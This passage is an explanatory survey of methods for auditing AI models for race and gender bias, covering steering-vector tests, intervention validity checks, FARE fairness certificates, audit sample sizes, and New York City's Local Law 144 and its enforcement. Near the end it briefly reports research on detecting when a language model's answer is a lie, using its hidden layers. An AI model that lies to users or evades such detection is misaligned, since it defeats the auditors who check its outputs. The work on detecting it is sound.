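The names are real inputs, and they moved every model in the same direction as steering did, even the finance model, where stating the gender had the opposite effect. This is the best evidence that steering can reveal a dependence on gender that a standard black-box test misses.

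The sizes of the gaps are harder to interpret. For Llama 3.1, the gap more than tripled when the researchers restricted the list to names recorded for only one sex, even though a name whose bearers are 95% female is already an obvious signal of gender. Names recorded for only one sex may also be rarer, or may be more common in particular communities, so gender may not explain the whole increase.

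The other check tested whether steering towards a gender also changes how the model treats credit history, savings and other legitimate inputs. For each input $x_i$, the researchers computed the first-order Sobol' index, the share of the variation in the output $y$ that the input explains on its own:

$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}\big(E[y \mid x_i]\big)}{\text{Var}(y)}$$

In Llama 3.1, credit history explained 33% of the variation without steering and 34% with it. For the five most important inputs in each of the four credit models, steering changed the index by at most 0.01, whereas adding names changed it by up to 0.07. Steering affected other inputs more in admissions, where the index for grades in Ministral fell from 0.63 to between 0.58 and 0.59.

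Steering evidently leaves the credit models' use of these inputs intact. But the index can't detect whether the vector encodes something besides gender. The gender vector was extracted from sentences about stereotypical traits, so its male end might also encode recklessness. Steering towards male would then raise every applicant's risk score. If all the scores rose by the same amount, credit history would explain as much of the variation as before.

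Cyberey and colleagues do not report steering with random vectors of the same length. This would be a useful further control, because in Nguyen and Tan's experiments, deleting a random subspace reduced bias almost as much as deleting the race subspace. Neither validity check covers race in the court task, where the largest scores occurred.

### From a slope to a gap between real applicants

A large slope does not necessarily produce a large gap between groups. If two groups of real applicants lie a distance $d$ apart along the vector, measured in units of $\lambda$, the expected gap between them is roughly

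$$\text{gap} \approx S \times d$$

Llama 3.1's slope of −5.1 and its gap of −0.7 are consistent if stating "female" instead of "male" moves the representation by only 0.14 units. In that case, the model's decisions would be sensitive to its representation of gender, but the stated gender would barely change that representation. Cyberey and colleagues measured the positions of names in a separate prompt that asked about the name's gender, not in the loan applications. Measuring positions in the applications would let an auditor predict the gap for real applicants.

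This calculation assumes that the model responds to a push in the same way as to a real difference between applicants. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how that assumption can fail. In their example, a small network assigns an input to class A if three internal units add up to more than zero. The researchers subtract the average class B vector from the average class A vector, and push class B inputs by the difference:

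| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, after the push | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, after the push | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The push moves both B inputs into class A. In case 1 it works entirely through unit 3, which no natural input activates. An auditor would conclude that the network uses the direction through unit 3, although it never does so on natural inputs. If the auditor moves the edited vector back to the nearest mixture of natural class A vectors, the effect disappears.

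Grant and colleagues also tested three common intervention methods on real networks, including shifting representations along a difference of averages. All three produced representations outside the natural distribution. This is harmless when it doesn't affect later layers, so it doesn't by itself invalidate an audit.

### Can an auditor detect an unnatural push?

A common safeguard is to check that edited representations stay close to natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), for example, reports that its interventions kept representations within the range of natural variation. It also reports that interventions one position away caused similar departures from natural representations but had very different effects.

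Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found that closeness to natural representations is, alone, a poor guide to whether an intervention's success is genuine. In four language models, they planted extra pathways that were inactive on every test prompt. By switching the pathways off, they identified exactly which interventions had succeeded through them. One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Two standard measures of distance from natural representations had AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46 for identifying these false successes, where 0.5 is chance, so the false successes tended to lie closer to natural representations than the genuine ones.

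Liu and Chen propose testing the later layers instead. They restrict each neuron in those layers to the range it shows on natural prompts with the same answer, then measure how much of the intervention's effect disappears. In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range.

That is some reassurance for steering audits, but the test misses one kind of false success almost entirely. It caught 80% to 94% of false successes when the planted pathway drove neurons outside their normal range, and at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. The tasks involved grammar and pronouns, not decisions about people. Cyberey and colleagues did not run a check of this kind on their credit or court results.

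An auditor could also use the method in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), which pushes a representation along the curved surface where natural representations lie instead of in a straight line. This would keep large pushes within the natural range, but Liu and Chen's results suggest that the auditor should still check the later layers.

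### An internal score for expertise

An auditor can also avoid pushing race or gender at all, by finding the model's internal score for something a decision should depend on and checking whether it changes with the person's group. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller did this for expertise. They averaged the representations of sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". If $e$ is the resulting vector and $h$ is the representation of the last token in a prompt, the expertise score is

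$$E = h \cdot \frac{e}{\lVert e \rVert}$$

They tested two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B on 2,000 work-related questions from 20 professions. Steering towards expertise made the two larger models' answers harder to read, as if for a more knowledgeable user, and steering away made them simpler. The researchers then asked whether to hire candidates, using the 111 résumés from Karvonen and Marks's experiments:

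| Model | Hired, steered towards expert | Hired, no steering | Hired, steered towards novice | Range across four race and gender groups, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% | 46.8% to 50.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% | 76.6% to 80.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% | 94.6% to 95.5% |

Steering therefore affects hiring, although hiring rates did not differ significantly between the groups. With so few résumés, the margin of error for each group's rate in Gemma 2 2B is about nine percentage points, so a gap of several points could go undetected.

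The evidence that race and gender affect the expertise score comes mainly from the work-related questions, where users described themselves with phrases such as "I'm a woman". In Gemma 2 2B, White and Black users had higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users. In Gemma 2 9B, Black, Hispanic and low-income users had high scores. The reading level of the answers hardly varied with race or gender, and Fuentes and Mueller conclude that behavioural tests underestimate what the models encode.

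Their results support this claim less clearly than they suggest. They report no significant differences by gender or race in the caption to the main comparison. They write that internal signals differ between groups in the hiring task, but an appendix reports no significant differences in expertise scores for that task either. The evidence is stronger for income, which affected both the score and the reading level of the answers.

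The researchers also compared the chat models with their base versions. Post-training generally raised the expertise scores without changing the order of the groups much. It also created a difference in reading level between self-described high-income and low-income users.

Llama 3 8B illustrates how the effect of steering along a feature can differ from the model's use of that feature on real inputs. Steering it towards "novice" cut its hiring rate by more than half, but without steering, the candidates it rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than those it hired (0.17 against 0.16). Steering may have worked through other qualities whose representations overlap with that of expertise. The vectors for adaptability and collaboration pointed in similar directions to the expertise vector, and steering with either also changed the hiring rate. The steering was also strong, since in the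 work-related questions Fuentes and Mueller moved representations by five or ten times the difference between the average expert sentence and the average novice sentence.

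## What a fairness certificate or a bias audit can establish

Probes, name swaps and steering audits can reveal that a model depends on a protected attribute, but a negative result doesn't rule it out. A fairness certificate offers more assurance because it is a proven upper limit on a measure of unfairness, such as the demographic parity gap. Laws on hiring software require less assurance. For example, the bias audits that New York City requires compare how often a tool selects people from different groups, without examining why.

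### The largest gap a representation allows

Suppose a model can give people $k$ different representations. Let $a_i$ be the share of group A that has representation $i$, and $b_i$ the share of group B. As before, a yes-or-no decision approves everyone whose representation is in some set $S$, so its parity gap is

$$\text{gap}(S) = \left|\sum_{i \in S} (a_i - b_i)\right|$$

To make the gap as large as possible, let $S$ contain every representation that is more common in A than in B, and nothing else. The gap is then the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions:

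$$TV = \sum_{i:\,a_i > b_i} (a_i - b_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |a_i - b_i|$$

The two sums are equal because each group's shares add up to 1, so the positive and negative differences have the same total size.

The set $S$ also defines a probe, which guesses A for anyone in $S$ and B for everyone else. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy in the two groups, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sum_{i \in S} a_i + 1 - \sum_{i \in S} b_i\right] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in S}(a_i - b_i)$$

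The best probe therefore uses the same set as the most unequal decision, and its balanced accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}TV$.

Suppose a lender's model represents each applicant as low, medium or high. In group A the shares are 20%, 30% and 50%, and in group B they are 50%, 30% and 20%. Approving only the "high" applicants produces a 30-point gap in approval rates, and no other rule based on these categories produces a larger one. The best probe for predicting an applicant's group from the category has a balanced accuracy of 65%.

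The formula converts any probe's accuracy into a gap in decisions between groups. After adversarial training, a probe could still recover race from one of the tweet classifiers with 63.1% accuracy, on data with equal numbers from each group. Using that probe to make decisions would produce a gap of $2 \times 0.631 - 1 = 0.262$, or 26.2 points. With 10,000 test tweets, the margin of error is about 2 points. The classifier's own predictions may have a much smaller gap, but its representation allows one of at least this size.

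A failed probe gives no such upper limit, because a better probe could still exist. In the earlier example with four kinds of biography, the trained linear probe scored 50%, but the largest possible gap was 100 points.

### Making the best probe countable

Proving an upper limit on the gap requires an upper limit on how well the best possible probe can perform. Many developers of adversarial training methods cite the formula above, then approximate the best probe with a small neural network. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) points out that this does not certify any upper limit, because nobody knows how far the network is from the best probe.

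They argue that a practical certificate must hold for any classifier later trained on the representation, work with a limited sample, and make no assumptions about the population. Earlier methods failed to meet at least one of these requirements. Some certificates covered only one family of classifiers, and others held only on average over many possible samples. Fair normalising flows, which Parikh and colleagues used on census data, have a certificate that is valid only if the developer can reliably estimate the distribution of the inputs, which usually requires assumptions about it.

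FARE (Fairness with Restricted Encoders) allows only a small number of representations, for example 50, so a developer can easily count how often each one occurs in each group. A developer can't do this with a neural network, which gives almost everyone a different representation.

The encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people with a series of questions, such as whether they have a degree. Everyone who ends up in the same leaf of the tree gets the same representation. Training picks questions that make this quantity small, averaged over the leaves:

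$$(1-\gamma)\cdot 2p(1-p) + \gamma\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - 2q(1-q)\right)$$

If the task is to predict high income and the protected attribute is sex, $p$ is the share of people in the leaf with high incomes and $q$ is the share who are women. The first term is small when most people in the leaf have the same outcome. The second term is zero when the leaf has equal numbers of women and men. The developer chooses $\gamma$, the weight on fairness.

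With the tree fixed, the certificate takes four steps:

1. Estimate each group's share of the population from the training data, with a margin of error.
2. Count the members of each group in every leaf, using people who were not in the training data. From the counts, calculate an upper limit on how well anyone could guess the group in that leaf.
3. Average these limits over the leaves, weighting each leaf by its share of a third set of people, and add an allowance for error in the weights. The result is $S^*$, an upper limit on the best probe's balanced accuracy.
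4. Report $T^* = 2S^* - 1$ as the certificate.

The chance of error is at most 0.5% in the first step, 4% in the second and 0.5% in the third, so the certificate holds with at least 95% confidence.

The certificate depends heavily on sample size. Suppose a tree has six leaves and the second step uses 1,000 people per leaf, with 520 women in each of three leaves and 520 men in each of the other three. The best guess of a person's sex from their leaf is right 52% of the time in this sample, a gap of 4 points. Allowing for sampling error in all six leaves at once raises the limit to about 56%, which gives a certificate of about 13 points. With 100 people per leaf in the same proportions, the limit is about 66% and the certificate about 32 points. These figures leave out the smaller allowances in the other steps.

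### What FARE achieved

Jovanović and colleagues tested FARE on US census records, where the task was to predict high income and the attribute was sex, and on health records, where the attribute was age. The most accurate versions came within 1.5 percentage points of a model without mitigation. Those versions also had the weakest certificates, as these results from one experiment show:

| Priority in training | Maximum number of leaves | Accuracy | Measured gap | Certified maximum gap |
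|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 3 | 73.5% | 0.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Fairness | 50 | 77.7% | 0.4 points | 8.2 points |
| Balanced | 5 | 80.0% | 5.7 points | 10.5 points |
| Balanced | 50 | 80.5% | 4.9 points | 19.1 points |
| Accuracy | 50 | 81.2% | 5.8 points | 30.3 points |

The last three versions have almost the same measured gap, but the certified maximum nearly triples. Part of the increase is statistical, because the more accurate trees may have leaves with very few people. The rest may be real, since a more detailed representation gives other classifiers more opportunity to discriminate, but the table doesn't show how much each effect contributes.

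To check a certificate, the researchers took one representation of the health records. Its original classifier was 79.3% accurate, with a measured gap of 26.2 points and a certified maximum of 39.1. They then trained 24 classifiers of various kinds on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible. All 24 had gaps below 39.1 points, but some trained only for accuracy had larger gaps than the original classifier. A developer who reported only the original 26.2 points could therefore have misled someone who used a different kind of classifier.

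The certificates were weaker when the researchers reused the representations to make five other predictions from the health records. For representations with a measured gap of at most 20 points, the certified maximum ranged from 48 to 73 points, and a maximum of 73 points rules out very little.

The 95% confidence also applies to only one encoder, which the developer has to choose before looking at the certification data. If a developer certifies 50 encoders and publishes only the lowest figure, the chance of error could be much higher than 5%. Jovanović and colleagues' main plots show the best certificates from many settings, so the confidence in those certificates may be somewhat below 95%.

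FARE can also certify equal opportunity, by applying the same steps to qualified people only, although this leaves fewer people in each leaf.

Even a strong certificate stops applying if a lender adds applicants' names or postcodes to the representation. The certificate also does not show that the encoder avoided using the group, since model 2's final answer in the lending example would receive a perfect parity certificate.

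### Certificates for individuals

Other methods certify individual fairness, which requires similar treatment of similar people. Such a certificate means that no permitted change to an application would alter the decision, or alter the score by more than a stated amount. The developer decides whether to permit changes only to the protected attribute or, for example, small changes in income as well. A pass from HyFair's solver is one such certificate.

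Individual certificates concern whether a model uses the protected attribute, while parity certificates concern disparity between groups, and neither implies the other. In the lending example, model 1 would pass an individual test but fail a parity test, and model 2 would do the reverse.

An individual certificate that covers every possible input describes the model alone, so it remains valid if different people start applying. But it covers only the changes on its list of permitted changes. If that list contained only sex, the certificate would not detect the hair-length model's reliance on a proxy.

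### How many people does an audit need?

Most models have no certificate, so auditors estimate the gap in the decisions the model actually makes. Suppose they sample $n$ people from each group and the approval rates are near 50%. The variance of each estimated rate is $0.25/n$, and the variance of the difference is twice that. To estimate the gap to within 1 point at 95% confidence, they need

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}} = 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = 0.5\left(\frac{1.96}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 19{,}200$$

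people in each group. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people, and a small group raises the total sharply:

| Margin of error | People per group, if the groups are equal | All applicants, if one group is 2% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 190 | 4,900 |
| 5 points | 770 | 19,600 |
| 2 points | 4,800 | 122,500 |
| 1 point | 19,200 | 490,000 |

When approval is rarer, an audit needs fewer people to reach the same margin of error. At approval rates near 10%, about 6,900 people per group are enough for a margin of 1 percentage point, but a 1-point gap also matters more when only 10% of people are approved.

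A counterfactual test needs a smaller sample because it compares each application with an altered copy of itself, and only the pairs with different decisions add to the uncertainty. If changing the name alters 5% of decisions, about 1,900 pairs give a margin of error of 1 percentage point. But the test measures the effect of the name, not the overall gap between groups.

#### Combinations of race and sex

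Checking race and sex separately can miss a gap between combinations of the two. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and a model approves 60 Black women, 60 White men, 40 Black men and 40 White women. The approval rate is 50% for women, men, Black applicants and White applicants, but it is 20 percentage points higher for Black women than for White women.

With two sexes and seven categories of race and ethnicity, there are 14 groups and 91 possible comparisons. Estimating each gap to within 1 point takes about 19,200 people per group, or about 269,000 in total even if the groups are equal in size. If the true gaps were all zero, an auditor who tested each comparison at the usual 5% level would still expect four or five false alarms. Guarding against false alarms across all 91 comparisons raises the requirement to roughly 60,000 people per group.

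#### Missing labels and new applicants

A larger sample doesn't remove the uncertainty created by applicants who leave their race or sex blank. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, and another 200 applicants don't state their sex. If all 200 are women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 33% (400 of 1,200) to 50% (600 of 1,200), depending on how many of the 200 were selected. The gap between men and women could then be anywhere from zero to 17 percentage points, while an audit that excludes the 200 would report 10.

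The population can also change after the audit. If a lender approves everyone with a steady job, two groups have equal approval rates in a city where 60% of each group has one, but their rates differ by 20 percentage points in a city where the shares are 70% and 50%. Chest X-ray models often lost their fairness at new hospitals, and FARE's results became somewhat worse when Jovanović and colleagues tested it on census data from the year after the training data.

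A bound on total variation distance also limits this kind of damage. If the distribution of representations moves by at most $\delta$ in each group, no decision's gap can grow by more than $2\delta$. A gap certified to be at most 10 points could therefore reach 20 after a shift of 5 points in each group. But measuring the shift is as hard as measuring the original distance between the groups.

### New York City's Local Law 144

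Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission an annual independent bias audit of certain automated hiring and promotion tools, publish a summary, and notify candidates. The law was the first of its kind in the United States, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026).

New York City's AI hiring law doesn't cover every automated tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who treats a résumé score as one factor among several may be exempt.

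For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share selected in each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. Dividing each rate by the highest one gives the impact ratio. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is

$$\frac{40/100}{50/100} = 0.8$$

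Federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats ratios below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it may face a discrimination claim under another law. The law also allows auditors to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

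The impact ratio measures disparity and doesn't show how the tool reached its decisions. In the lending example, the ratio would be 0.6 for model 1 and a perfect 1 for model 2, although only model 2 uses the group.

When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may be far from the employer's real cut-off. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 150 of them come from group A, the interview rates are 15% and 5%, for a ratio of 0.33.

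### What the published audits contain

An early search in *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found only 13 different audit reports. Wright and colleagues could not conclude that other employers were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published audit judged its tool exempt or ignored the law.

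Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits of particular tools. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. These results are compatible because the reports contained about 30 ratios each, so a report could easily include one low ratio even if low ratios were rare.

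Some low ratios may be due to chance. If a tool selects half of all applicants regardless of group, two groups of 100 will still produce a ratio below 0.8 about one time in ten. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found involved race, alone or in combination with sex.

Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be if all the unidentified applicants belonged to the group in question, as in the example with 200 blank forms. On that assumption, which they acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they instead divided the unidentified applicants in the same proportions as the identified ones, the figure was 28%.

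An audit may also contain little or no data from the employer that publishes it. The law lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool, even if those employers apply different cut-offs or hire for different jobs. When there are too few real records, auditors may use test data, as they did in about 16% of the reports. In at least one case, the auditor had created the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so equal results would be no evidence about the tool.

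Auditors even calculated the ratios differently. The law requires them to divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had left the group with the highest rate out of the comparison.

### Weak enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review that called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints, but DLA Piper reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

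The department had found one problem in 32 published audits. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. Employers therefore had little reason to fear the penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. Better enforcement would lead to more audits with fewer errors, but the law would still require only selection rates and impact ratios.

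### Legal duties in late 2026

Elsewhere, lawmakers have delayed or dropped broader requirements. The EU's AI Act classifies systems used in employment and credit assessment as high-risk, and its main duties for such systems were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

The amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could make audits more informative, since an auditor who isn't allowed to record race or disability can't measure gaps between those groups.

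Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess their systems' impact every year. The state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law removes both duties but keeps requirements for disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

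Since January 2026, Illinois civil rights law has instead required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses, as Cunningham and Witt (2026) report. The ban applies whether or not anyone has audited the tool, but a rejected applicant still needs evidence of discrimination, which the notice doesn't provide.

### Access, data and compute

Auditors often ask for access to a model's internals, and companies often refuse in order to protect trade secrets and personal data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests how much this access helps compared with two other resources: the number of queries an auditor can make and the computing power available for the analysis.

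The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding a parity gap in some and penalising it in others. They then trained a second network, the auditor, to estimate a classifier's gap from its responses to between 4 and 100 queries. They varied the auditor's size from 500 to 200,000 parameters. They also varied its inputs, starting with the classifier's final answers and then adding its raw scores and its hidden layers, one at a time.

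| Resource increased | Reduction in the average error of the estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Queries (when the auditing network had 10,000 parameters or more) | 4 to 10 points |
| Size of the auditing network | 2 to 10 points |
| Access to the classifier's internals | 1 to 3 points |

Access helped least because a parity gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An auditor who can see the outputs already has the relevant information and mainly needs more outputs.

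The benefit may be smaller in real audits. The classifiers had only five inputs, and the auditing network learned from more than 1,100 similar classifiers whose gaps the researchers already knew, which a real auditor rarely has. An auditor who only counted decisions on 100 queries, 50 per group, would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The comparison also uses the best of 64 runs for each setting, which makes the estimates look more reliable than those from a single run would be.

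Access mattered much more when the researchers instead tried to detect whether a language model's answer was a lie. An auditing network had an average AUC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, and reached 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer. The advantage was less reliable on new kinds of lies, where more access sometimes made detection worse.

An audited firm can influence the result, and Goyal and colleagues find that detecting this takes more access than measuring a gap does.

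They recommend that regulators specify access, data and computing power together, based on the purpose of the audit. Complete records of applicants and their race and sex would help more than the model's weights in calculating an impact ratio, but a steering audit requires the weights.
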